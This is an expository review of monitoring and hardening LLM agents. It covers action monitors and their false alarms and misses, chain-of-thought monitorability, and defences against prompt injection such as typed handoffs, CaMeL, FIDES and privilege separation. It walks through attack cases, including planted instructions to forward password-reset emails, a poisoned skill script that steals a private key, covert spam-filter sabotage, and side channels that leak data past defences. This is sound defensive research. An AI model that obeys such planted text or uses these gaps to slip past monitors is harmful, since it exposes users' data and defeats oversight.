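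The rules for a programming agent apply whenever it tries to run Python, and their conditions inspect the source text. One condition checks for web addresses outside an approved list. Given 750 risky requests in 25 categories, the agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). Wang and colleagues report a rate above 90%, which fits these counts if we exclude two categories in which the programs did not contain the requested fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

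The robot's rules did better than the code rules, but the two tests differed in their tasks and rules as well as their action format. Wang and colleagues also wrote the code rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, and they did not run them on ordinary programming work, so the false-alarm rate there is unknown. Good rules were not easy to write for typed actions either, as the ones OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot caught only 71% of the hazards.

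### Monitors that read the call in context

Someone has to anticipate a harm to write a rule against it. A language model can instead judge each proposed call against the user's request. In one case from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of covert sabotage, an agent has to improve several employees' spam filters. A hidden instruction tells it to add a filter that deletes security notifications about GitHub sign-ins. The harmful call creates a filter, as the legitimate calls do, so a monitor needs the user's request to see that the user didn't ask for this one.

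*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such a monitor into the agent loop. The monitor receives the visible request, the steps so far, and the proposed tool's name, arguments and description. It returns a decision to allow or block the call, a suspicion score from 0 to 100, a reason, and advice for the agent. A trigger module decides which calls can proceed or stop without consulting the monitor, and a feedback module helps the agent continue after a blocked call. Another model tunes all three modules on sample tasks, changing one at a time.

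The table shows results with the small model Qwen3-8B as the monitor. "Both" is the share of cases in which the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed. AgentDyn hides its malicious instructions in tool results.

| | SHADE-Arena: task done | Attack failed | Both | AgentDyn: task done | Attack failed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 41.9% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 92.5% | 86.9% | 81.6% |
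| Untuned monitor, every step | 29.4% | 94.1% | 23.5% | 13.6% | 100% | 13.6% |
| HARDE | 50.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% |

On AgentDyn, the untuned monitor blocked every attack, but it also blocked nearly all legitimate work. Its inputs were typed, so typing did not prevent these false alarms. The researchers attribute the excessive blocking to the model's short context window and poor judgement over long tasks.

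With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the monitor, HARDE reached 50.0% on the combined measure for SHADE-Arena. Removing the feedback module cut that to 15.4%, so much of the benefit came from helping the agent recover after a block. SHADE-Arena has only 17 cases, three of which were used for tuning, so one or two cases can change these percentages considerably. The HARDE experiments did not vary the action format, so they can't show how much the typed fields helped.

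### The same action in four formats

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, did vary the format. They took 1,938 labelled actions from AgentDojo and AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, and rewrote each one while leaving the user's request and the history alone. An email would look roughly like this, with the subject and body omitted:

```
JSON:    send_email {"to": "dana.reyes@example.com"}
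Python:  send_email(to="dana.reyes@example.com")
Shell:   send_email --to dana.reyes@example.com
Prose:   I will send an email to dana.reyes@example.com.
```

Software produced the Python and shell versions, parsed them back and kept only those that reproduced the original call. A language model wrote the prose versions, which had to include every argument value word for word. Eleven model-based monitors, called guards, then judged the actions. To allow for random variation, the researchers also measured how often adding only spaces changed a guard's verdict.

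The strongest general-purpose models barely reacted. Claude Sonnet 5's false alarms on AgentDojo rose by 2.5 percentage points with shell commands, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change a single verdict. Most of the guards trained specially for agents reacted strongly:

| Guard, on AgentDojo | Detection, JSON | False alarms, JSON | Detection, change with shell | False alarms, change with shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
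| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| StepGuard | 99% | 4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| TS-Guard | 88% | 8% | +6.6 | +21.2 |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 40% | +6.2 | +26.8 |
| AgentDoG | 100% | 63% | 0.0 | +29.8 |
| Safiron | 31% | 16% | +34.9 | +47.1 |

*ToolSafe* (2026) introduced TS-Guard, which was trained to judge whether a request is harmful, whether a proposed action is linked to an outside attack, and whether the call is safe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that the actions in its training data had JSON arguments. But StepGuard was also trained on JSON and stayed stable, so JSON training alone does not explain the difference. The last three guards in the table normally judge plans or whole histories, and they were weak on these tasks even with JSON.

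The prose versions changed few verdicts among the seven guards that could read them. This is evidence that a capable model doesn't need typed fields to understand an action. It is weaker evidence about real prose actions, because the test sentences contained every value, while real ones may omit the subject line or leave it unclear which Dana the agent means.

TS-Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless actions, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. This drop alone doesn't establish Demirkiran and Ernstberger's conclusion that TS-Guard lost some of its ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. It caught more harmful actions but also raised more false alarms, which could happen if it had only become more likely to flag any action. A higher threshold for flagging shell commands might recover the lost accuracy.

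A forty-line parser that turned the commands back into JSON removed the effect completely. The parser works because each command in the test has one tool name and fixed values. It would not recover a recipient that a program looks up while running.

### Monitoring agents that use a computer

Real shell commands are less tidy than these. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a working terminal in a sandbox and 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing credentials. Nine models served as agents and four as monitors. A monitor judged the run at every step, and a task counted as detected if the monitor raised at least one alarm.

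The monitors detected 77% of the tasks on average. On a second set of 52 typical chatbot requests, such as asking for fake news, detection ranged from 83% to 100%. Tian and colleagues suggest that a single written answer is easier to judge than a series of commands. The study did not measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

In one task, the agent had to secretly copy the user's photos into a folder so that they could be stolen later. It created a folder named `upload` and copied the image files into it. A monitor that was given only the commands did not flag the task, since a backup would look the same. A monitor that was also given the agent's reasoning did flag it. A typed `copy_files(source, destination)` call would have contained the same information as the commands, so using one would not have helped the first monitor.

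When monitors did not receive the agents' reasoning, average detection across all agents and monitors fell from 77% to 65%. Tian and colleagues call the benefit of reasoning modest, and this difference probably overstates it. Monitors that received the reasoning also received the task instruction, which often stated the harmful purpose outright. The condition without reasoning also left out tasks that the agent had refused at once, which changed the mix of tasks. Three of the agents refused at most one of the 52 tasks, so their two conditions are nearly comparable, and detection for these agents fell only from 74% to 72%.

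An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor too. When an agent overheated a processor and shut the machine down, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning classified the commands as a legitimate stress test. It flagged the same commands when it saw them without the reasoning.

Hierarchical summaries helped more consistently. The monitor first summarises each interaction, then combines the summaries into a report on the whole run. This improved detection by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the newer of two Claude monitors. The method suits harm spread over several steps, because the monitor bases its final judgement on the pattern across them. It is less suited to prevention, since the pattern may become clear only after the agent has done some of the damage.

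### A field for reasons

If an agent's written reasoning helps a monitor, a format that leaves no room for reasoning could make oversight worse. For example, a grammar that accepts only a tool name and arguments would prevent an agent from writing "I'm copying these for later upload" before its call.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this concern. It tested small models that pass their input through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the final output did much worse than those that saw the reasoning. In several examples, the final answer left out the clue that had influenced the model, although the reasoning mentioned it.

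The concern applies only when the constraint covers the whole output. Native tool calling usually lets a model write text before a call, and a developer can constrain the call alone. A developer who needs a fully typed output can add a string field:

```json
{
  "reason": "The user asked me to tell Dana Reyes about the new time.",
  "to": "dana.reyes@example.com",
  "subject": "Budget meeting",
  "body": "Thursday's meeting now starts at 3 p.m."
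}
```

A model writes a call from left to right, so a reason that comes after the recipient can't influence the choice of recipient. A reason written first can influence the choice, but it may not. The schema can require a reason but can't ensure that it is true, so the model may write an acceptable explanation and choose the recipient because of something else in its context, such as a planted instruction.

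*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its output, from monitorable reasoning, which a monitor can use to detect dangerous actions. A partly unfaithful explanation can still expose a bad plan, but a readable one doesn't help a monitor if the model did the relevant reasoning without writing it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that existing tests don't distinguish models that need to write out their reasoning from models that merely tend to. This matters for a `reason` field because a model that must work through a complicated theft in text would probably reveal it somewhere, while choosing one wrong address needs little written reasoning.

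Training can change what a model's reasoning reveals. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) collects cases in which frontier models' visible reasoning did not match their later answer or action. It also reports a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative. None of these studies reports a comparable result for a short `reason` field.

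ToolRosetta tested the effect of removing the written rationale while keeping the call the same. On AgentDojo, Claude's false alarms fell by 3.2 points and its detection rate did not change. The researchers attribute this to the rationales repeating planted instructions. Without the rationale, Llama 4 Maverick raised more false alarms and missed more harmful actions.

How much the rationale helps also depends on what else the monitor sees. On AgentHarm, removing the rationale lowered Gemini's detection by 4.4 points when Gemini could not see the user's request, but did not lower it when Gemini could. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, Gemini gave the same verdict with and without the request in all 3,660 comparisons, because the history already contained the evidence. A monitor that could see only typed calls would have neither the request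 nor the history.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used a model's internal activity instead of written reasons. They trained simple classifiers on the activity just before each action to predict whether the model needed a tool and whether the next call was low, medium or high risk. The risk labels describe the kind of action. Reading data counts as low risk, for example, and outbound communication as high. Such a classifier would rate an email as high risk whether it contained a meeting update or a leaked password, and the tool name `send_email` is already enough to give that rating. The classifier could be more informative when the agent's only tool is a command line, since the tool name doesn't then show the kind of action, but the developer needs access to the model's internals.

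### Recording effects instead of calls

A monitor can also watch what happens when the action runs. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records its system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or contact hosts. The record includes every program the agent starts, whatever format it uses to start them.

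In one example, an agent uses a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts, to check a list of citations. An attacker has added a line telling the agent to run `sync_cache.sh`. The agent's log shows only that one command finished successfully, but the system calls show that the script opened the user's private key and connected to an unfamiliar host. A typed call such as `run_script(name="sync_cache.sh")` would have been no more informative than the logged command.

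AgentSpy's security rules forbid reading secrets, changing files outside the workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining privileges, and contacting unapproved hosts. These are exact rules over names and arguments, much like Progent's. The operating system's interface is also typed, so AgentSpy applies its rules there, where a file path or host has a definite value even if the agent's program computed it.

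Bühler and colleagues tested five tasks, each with a different kind of attack. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 injected runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18. It raised no alarm in the 32 runs in which the agent did not carry out an attack. This is encouraging, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, and the runs covered only five tasks.

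All four misses came from the same attack, which added a malicious remote address to a code repository's settings. The change stayed inside the workspace and would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that address. The harm is again spread over time, and lower-level recording did not reveal it.

When the email assistant sends a message, the system calls might show only an encrypted connection to the mail server, and they would look much the same whether the recipient was Dana Reyes or Dana Cole. The typed call identifies the recipient. When a tool runs a script, the system calls show the script's file and network activity, which the typed call does not. An agent with both kinds of tool therefore needs monitoring at both levels. AgentSpy also lets an attack run to completion so that it can record each step, which makes it better suited to testing an agent in isolation than to protecting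 a live mailbox.

### Comparing formats at a fixed false-alarm rate

ToolRosetta is the closest existing test of whether typed calls are easier to monitor, but it compares guards at whatever threshold each one uses, and it did not test clicks, rule-based monitors or programs that compute their arguments. No published experiment appears to compare detection across formats at the same false-alarm rate.

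Such an experiment would start with pairs of actions in a simulated environment, one acceptable and one unacceptable, such as the same email sent to the right Dana and to the wrong one. The researchers would express every action as a native call, a shell command, a Python program, a sentence and a series of clicks. They would run each version and keep only the actions whose five versions produced the same final state, much as Liu, Tan and colleagues did with their 32 schemas.

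Each monitor would give an action $a$ in format $f$ a suspicion score $s_f(a)$. On a separate set of acceptable actions, the researchers would choose a threshold $\tau_f$ for each format so that

$$P(s_f(a) > \tau_f \mid a \text{ acceptable}) = 0.01$$

and then compare the detection rates

$$D_f = P(s_f(a) > \tau_f \mid a \text{ unacceptable})$$

They would also report results with the JSON threshold applied to every format. If TS-Guard had only become more likely to flag shell commands, $D_f$ would recover once those commands had their own threshold, but it would stay low if TS-Guard could no longer tell the actions apart.

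Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% requires many acceptable actions. With 2,000 of them, about 20 false alarms would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. ToolRosetta's AgentDojo set has 868 acceptable actions.

The model-based monitors could stay the same across formats, but a rule about the `to` field has no direct equivalent for a click. The fairest approach is probably to give equally skilled people the same time to write rules for each format. A rule usually gives a yes or no rather than a score, so the researchers would have to set the other monitors to the rule's false-alarm rate before comparing them.

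The monitors should see the same request and history in every format. A second set of runs would remove only the agent's reasoning, which would avoid the ambiguity in the computer-use results. The researchers should also report four kinds of harm separately: a wrong value in a typed field, harmful content in free text, harm spread over several actions, and harm visible only on the screen. Typed calls would probably help most with wrong values, and little or not at all with harmful text. An average over all four would depend mostly on how many cases of each kind the researchers included.

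False alarms should be counted per task. The assistant that followed up on a missing reply needed five JSON calls but only one script. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each action, the JSON version has a 4.9% chance of at least one, compared with 1% for the script. Comparing false alarms per action would hide this difference, which users would notice as more frequent interruptions.

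## Whether typed interfaces make agents harder to hijack

A monitor judges an action after the agent has proposed it, but a typed interface may make an attack less likely to work in the first place. A developer can apply a schema to the agent's own calls, which limits what a hijacked agent can do, or to the data that reaches the agent from outside, which limits what an attacker can tell it. Most tool schemas cover only the agent's calls, but the strongest results against hijacking come from restricting the incoming data.

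### Limits on the agent's own calls

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to go through the unread mail and answer any meeting requests. One email comes from a stranger and contains a prompt injection, a planted instruction to forward the latest password-reset email to the stranger's address. If the assistant obeys, it writes a call like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "input": {"to": "stranger@example.net", "subject": "Fwd: Reset your password", "body": "..."}
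}
```

The call satisfies the open version of the schema, and constrained decoding would only have helped the assistant to write it correctly. Tighter restrictions leave the attacker with less:

| Restriction on the assistant | What the planted instruction can still achieve |
|---|---|
| `to` accepts any text | The reset email goes to the stranger |
| `to` accepts only three contacts | Any text goes to any of the three |
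| `reply(body)`, where the application fills in the recipient | Any text goes to whoever wrote the email, including the stranger |
| No tool that sends mail | No email goes out, but the assistant can still mislead its user |

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a banking task from AgentDojo in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well, so the hijacked agent makes two payments when the user wanted one. A schema that accepts only approved billers would block the payment to the attacker, but not a second payment to an approved biller. To prevent that, the application would have to count payments separately, because the schema checks each call on its own.

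Planted text also tends to end up in free-string fields. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) tested typed calls for a smart lamp, using attack templates from AgentDojo. Of the 160 calls the models made, 7 rebooted the lamp on the attacker's instruction, and the other 153 copied the planted text into the lamp's label. Those 153 calls were not all harmless, because some of the attacks aimed to produce an overlong label. Any agent that later read the label would also read the planted instruction.

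Removing tools is a blunter limit. If the user wants only a summary of the unread mail, the application can withhold `send_email`. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that commits to the tools it needs for a task, after which software disables the rest. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a similar measure, a fence, that revokes every tool that planted text might lead the agent to misuse, by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. With a session fence, the agent gets the tools back only in a new session.

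These measures don't help when the agent needs the dangerous tool after reading untrusted content. For example, an email assistant answering a meeting request has to read a stranger's email and then send a reply.

### Limits on what reaches the deciding model

The meeting task is safer if two models share it. A quarantined model reads the stranger's email but has no tools. A privileged model has the tools and decides what to do, but never sees the email. The quarantined model can pass on only an object such as this:

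```json
{
  "is_meeting_request": true,
  "slot": "thu_15"
}
```

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) calls such a message a handoff and allows four types in it: integers, floating-point numbers, booleans, and choices from a fixed list that the developer has vetted. A handoff may combine several fields of these types or contain a short array of them. Constrained decoding forces the quarantined model's output to match the schema.

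The planted instruction may take over the quarantined model completely. That model can then return `false` or the wrong slot, but its output has no field where it could mention a password-reset email, so the privileged model never receives the instruction and can't follow it.

The system must still pass some text along, such as the location of the meeting. Jacob and colleagues put this text in an opaque variable, which the privileged model can place in a calendar entry without reading the contents. Ordinary software then replaces the variable with the text.

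### How much an attacker can convey

The number of values a handoff permits sets a ceiling on how much an attacker can convey through it. With $N$ permitted values, the capacity in bits is at most

$$C = \log_2 N$$

| Permitted content | Number of values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A boolean | $2$ | 1 bit |
| One of eight choices | $8$ | 3 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | $11 \times 11 = 121$ | about 7 bits |
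| 200 printable characters | $95^{200}$ | about 1,300 bits |

The last row counts the 95 printable characters of ASCII, the basic English character set. Two hundred characters are more than enough for an instruction to forward an email.

A small capacity also limits how many things the agent can do. If the user's request, the calendar and any random choices stay the same, the privileged model's actions depend only on the handoff, so $N$ possible handoffs lead to at most $N$ courses of action. A developer can run the agent on both values of a boolean, or on all 121 pairs of scores, and check the results, but can't do this for $95^{200}$ strings.

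An array without a length limit removes this protection. Each item from a list of eight choices adds 3 bits, so 438 items carry as much information as the 200 characters. A long array of integers could also encode a sentence as character codes, which a capable model might decode. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap arrays at a small length.

Integers need a limit for the same reason, since a 396-digit integer can take more values than the 200-character string. The schema should therefore give a range as well as the type `integer`. Anthropic's strict mode doesn't enforce numeric ranges, so a developer who relies on it needs a validator between the two models. Capacity also adds up over repeated handoffs if the privileged model retains them. Twenty emails that each produce two scores can carry about 138 bits.

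These limits don't ensure that a value is true. A stranger who falsely writes that the budget meeting has moved to 5 p.m. may get the quarantined model to return `thu_17` without planting any instruction. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

The harm from a false value depends on how the privileged model uses it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that gathers the month's invoices for an accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns a boolean for whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by submitting an actual invoice. If the boolean were `approve_refund`, the attacker could get a refund they weren't owed by causing the model to return a single false value.

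### Three agents with typed handoffs

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary and a defended version of each of three agents. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Model | Utility, ordinary | Utility, defended | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
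| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store, for a product that matches a user's request. The attacker edits one review to falsely warn that the product is banned, so that the agent will buy something else. In the defended version, a quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product. The agent sees the median scores, which barely change when one score among many is false.

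The defence did not reduce this agent's performance, but the task was a lenient test of whether it would. A purchase succeeds if the product has the attributes and price the user asked for. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write them. An agent that ignored the reviews might therefore have scored about as well.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email, and a malicious recipient asks it for the user's private event details. The quarantined model reduces the email thread to a list of time slots. A leak counted only if a marker phrase from the event descriptions appeared in an outgoing email, so the measure excludes what the recipient can still learn about when the user is free from the times the agent proposes.

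The bug-fixing agent needs much more information from the untrusted text. An attacker inserts into the bug report a request to create an unrelated file, and the ordinary agent almost always creates it. In the defended version, the quarantined model is a coding agent that explores the repository. It returns a category for the bug, an estimate of how extensive the fix will be, and a list of code regions, each with a file number, a role and line numbers. Another model, which sees this output but not the bug report, writes three plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report returns the number of the best plan, and the privileged agent carries it out on a clean copy of the code.

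This version fixed about a third fewer bugs than the ordinary one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to how much the natural-language detail in bug reports matters. Line numbers, for example, can show where a program fails but not what its author wanted it to do. The researchers also had to do considerable testing to find a schema that worked.

The zeros follow from the design, so the attacks mainly tested whether the software implemented it correctly. In the bug-fixing case, the guarantee holds only if the repository's files contain no planted instructions, because the privileged agent reads them directly.

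### The dual-model pattern, CaMeL and FIDES

Typed handoffs build on the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In its stricter form, the privileged model handles untrusted content only through variables. For example, it can use a quarantined model to find an email address in a document, then call `send_email` with the variable as the recipient, without seeing the address. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the original proposal also let the privileged model see restricted outputs. The idea behind typed handoffs therefore predates the work of Jacob and colleagues, who extended it to combinations of types and tested it.

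The pattern prevents planted text from adding a tool call, but the text can still change a value in a call that is already planned. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model drafts a reply using the user's private notes and an attacker's email. Text planted in the email makes the model quote the notes in its reply, which the planned call then sends to the attacker.

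CaMeL adds a program and a set of policies. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program before any untrusted data arrives. For a meeting request, the program might be:

```python
message = latest_email()
slot = quarantined_model(message, "Which slot does this email propose?")
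if is_free(slot):
    reply(message, "That time works for me.")
else:
    reply(message, "Sorry, I'm busy then.")
```

The email can determine which branch runs, but neither branch forwards a password reset. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can select among the program's paths but can't add one. CaMeL's interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against policies at every tool call. A policy could stop the private notes from going to someone without permission to read them.

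The program above still reveals one bit, because the sender learns whether the user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a similar program that sends an attacker 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. Both numbers are constants, so a privacy tag on the data that selected the branch doesn't prevent the leak unless the interpreter also tracks branches.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results CaMeL's developers reported. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded. The developers also demonstrated two side channels, which leak information indirectly, much as the branches do.

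FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the privileged model continue planning as results arrive. It attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether the data is trustworthy and one for who may read it. When the model reads several pieces, its context takes on the most restrictive combination of their labels. A policy can then forbid the model from sending email once its context contains anything untrusted.

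FIDES keeps untrusted results out of the context by storing them in variables. This is enough for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent, which one fixed sequence of calls can solve whatever the data contains. It is not enough for a request to complete the items due today in a to-do app, because the calls depend on what is on the list. For such tasks, the privileged model can query a quarantined model, and constrained decoding makes the answer fit a schema. The answer's label also records its type, so a policy can accept a boolean from an untrusted email but reject a string.

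With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same kind of enforcement, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the policies, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough without a check on the calls.

Microsoft offers an experimental version of FIDES in its Agent Framework. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the software treats it as untrusted and public by default. Treating it as untrusted is cautious, but treating it as public could let an agent post the contents of an unlabelled private file.

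The table compares the four designs by what their privileged model may receive from untrusted sources.

| Design | What may reach the privileged model | What it guarantees | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern, strict form | Names of variables | Planted text can't add a call | Change values in planned calls |
| CaMeL | Nothing before it writes the program | Calls follow the program and satisfy the policies | Supply false values that the policies allow, or use side channels |
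| FIDES | Variables, typed answers or labelled text | Calls that violate the label policies don't run | Influence any call that the policies allow |
| Typed handoffs | Small typed values | No free text from the attacker reaches the privileged model | Supply false values |

Strict rules about where values come from can catch some false values, but they also stop agents from completing many legitimate tasks. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The agent reads the invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The agent's plan matches the user's request, and only the account number is wrong. Their system prevents untrusted data from determining sensitive actions. It reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because legitimate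 tasks often need a value from an outside source.

All these designs rely on the developer's own definitions, and schemas or tool descriptions from untrusted parties can themselves weaken the safeguards.

### Free text between agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents that instruct each other in prose. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one from three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants. One agent queried the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Another, the orchestrator, had the results summarised and passed them to the third agent, which sent messages.

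The first two agents followed their programs as intended. But the orchestrator put the summary inside its written request to the third agent, and that agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. It wrote a program that sent Julie the summary and also emailed the data to the attacker, so the system failed even though each agent's own guarantee held.

The researchers' remedy is a protocol with two channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads trusted instructions from one channel, and untrusted data arrives through the other as variables that model can't read. A typed handoff would also have stopped the attack, but it couldn't have carried the summary that Julie was supposed to get.

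On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the protocol. The small difference between the last two figures may understate the protocol's benefit, because not all of the attacks targeted the boundary between agents. The constructed attack is better evidence of what could happen when an attacker knows about that boundary. CaMeL had no policies set in these experiments, and a policy against sending applicant data outside the company could have blocked the email.

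*PerMIT* (2026) applies the same separation to an agent's memory. Its privileged model receives only acknowledgements, failure notices, accept-or-reject decisions, references to stored items, and the exact text of trusted items. An instruction that an attacker planted in memory therefore can't reach this model as readable text.

### JSON formatting without separation

JSON formatting alone protects agents much less than these designs do. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested JSON formatting, privilege separation, and the two combined as defences for an email assistant running on GPT-5-mini. From 22,899 attacks in an earlier public challenge, they kept the 649 that succeeded against a single agent and ran them against each defence.

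| Defence | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent that writes a JSON summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, with prose between them | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, with JSON between them | 0 | 0% |

In the two-agent versions, a reader agent sees the raw email but can only store a summary, and an actor agent that can send email sees only that summary. The single agent in the first row still has both the raw text and the sending tool, so the JSON doesn't keep the attack away from the agent that can act on it. This agent did worst against attacks that tried to steal data, 28.3% of which succeeded.

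The JSON in this study isn't a typed handoff in Jacob and colleagues' sense, because it includes a summary of the email's body and a list of action items, both in free text. Injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries in the full defence. A checker looked for suspicious patterns, but the researchers had set it to record them without blocking anything. Cheng and Tsao argue that the summaries stripped the attacks of their persuasive framing. GPT-5-mini happened to write those summaries that way, but that doesn't guarantee it will do the same with other emails.

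The comparison is much stronger evidence for separation than for JSON. The difference between two successes and none is too small to attribute to the format, and seeing none in 649 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%.

The researchers kept only attacks that had already beaten the single agent, so the attacks' success rate against it is 100% by construction. Some of those attacks may have succeeded by chance and would have failed against the same agent on a second try, which would exaggerate the benefit of every defence. The researchers also didn't run the other 22,250 attacks against the defended versions, so they can't rule out that some would have worked there.

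None of the attacks was adaptive. They were written for a different system, and nobody revised them to survive summarisation or exploit the free-text fields.

### Attackers who know the defence

Tests with fixed attacks have misled researchers before. Narisetty and colleagues recount that Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks for twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Those defences used prompts, filters or extra training to make a model resist planted text. Software that restricts an agent's calls may be harder to beat, because the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit.

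Narisetty and colleagues tested this with Progent, which applies rules to tool calls and their arguments. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and performed banking, messaging and office tasks from AgentDojo. The adaptive attack targeted the step that updates the rules during a task, the only part of Progent that depends on a language model's judgement. It presented the malicious action as routine and already authorised by the user.

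| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the attack itself was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its mild wording made the agent less likely to obey, and that this outweighed any gain from manipulating the rule updates. They tried only one handwritten template and did not use an automated search for better wording. The office tasks also added little information, since no attack on them succeeded even without a defence.

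Progent reduced task completion much more here than in Shi and colleagues' own tests, in which the agent completed about as many tasks with the rules as without them. The same small model wrote the rules in this experiment, so poor rules may explain much of the difference. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Defences against hijacking can perform worse when the agent works through a command line. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style defence to shell commands and tested each on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task per model. Neither defence measurably reduced the attack success rate. The only clear change was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent, where the rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. *INFUSE* cautions that these results apply only to its own adaptations. A plausible reason is that a shell command is a single string, so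 rules that check typed fields have little to check.

Benchmarks can also overrate a defence that ignores incoming content. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that most existing benchmarks specify the whole task in the user's prompt. They built a benchmark with tasks that depend on what the agent finds, where it might have to follow a configuration file, for example, and tested eight defences on it. None combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Some of the defences that restrict an agent's actions took up to three times the computation, while others refused so early that the agent was little use.

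Neither *INFUSE* nor Narisetty and colleagues tested typed handoffs, and Jacob and colleagues used one fixed attack text for each of their agents. An adaptive attacker would look for the permitted value that does the most damage. If the handoff is small, a developer can test every permitted value. For the shopping agent, that would mean feeding in all 121 pairs of median scores and checking which product it buys, without having to guess how an attacker might phrase a review. The bug-fixing agent has far too many combinations of files and line numbers to test them all, so its developer would have to search for harmful ones.

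### Planning for attacks that succeed

OpenAI expects some attacks to get through, and its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection an open challenge for agent security. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the more effective attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people. One example, which looked like a routine follow-up email about a company's restructuring materials, worked half the time in tests. For a filter, recognising such a message is much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

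OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who may believe a false story but can't refund more than a fixed amount, because separate software enforces the limit. An attack needs both a source, such as an email the agent reads, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. ChatGPT checks whether a link would send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way.

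The same approach would let the email assistant answer Dana Reyes freely, but once it had read a stranger's email, it would have to ask for approval before sending anything to a new address. This check uses the typed `to` field to limit harm even if the stranger's email has hijacked the assistant.

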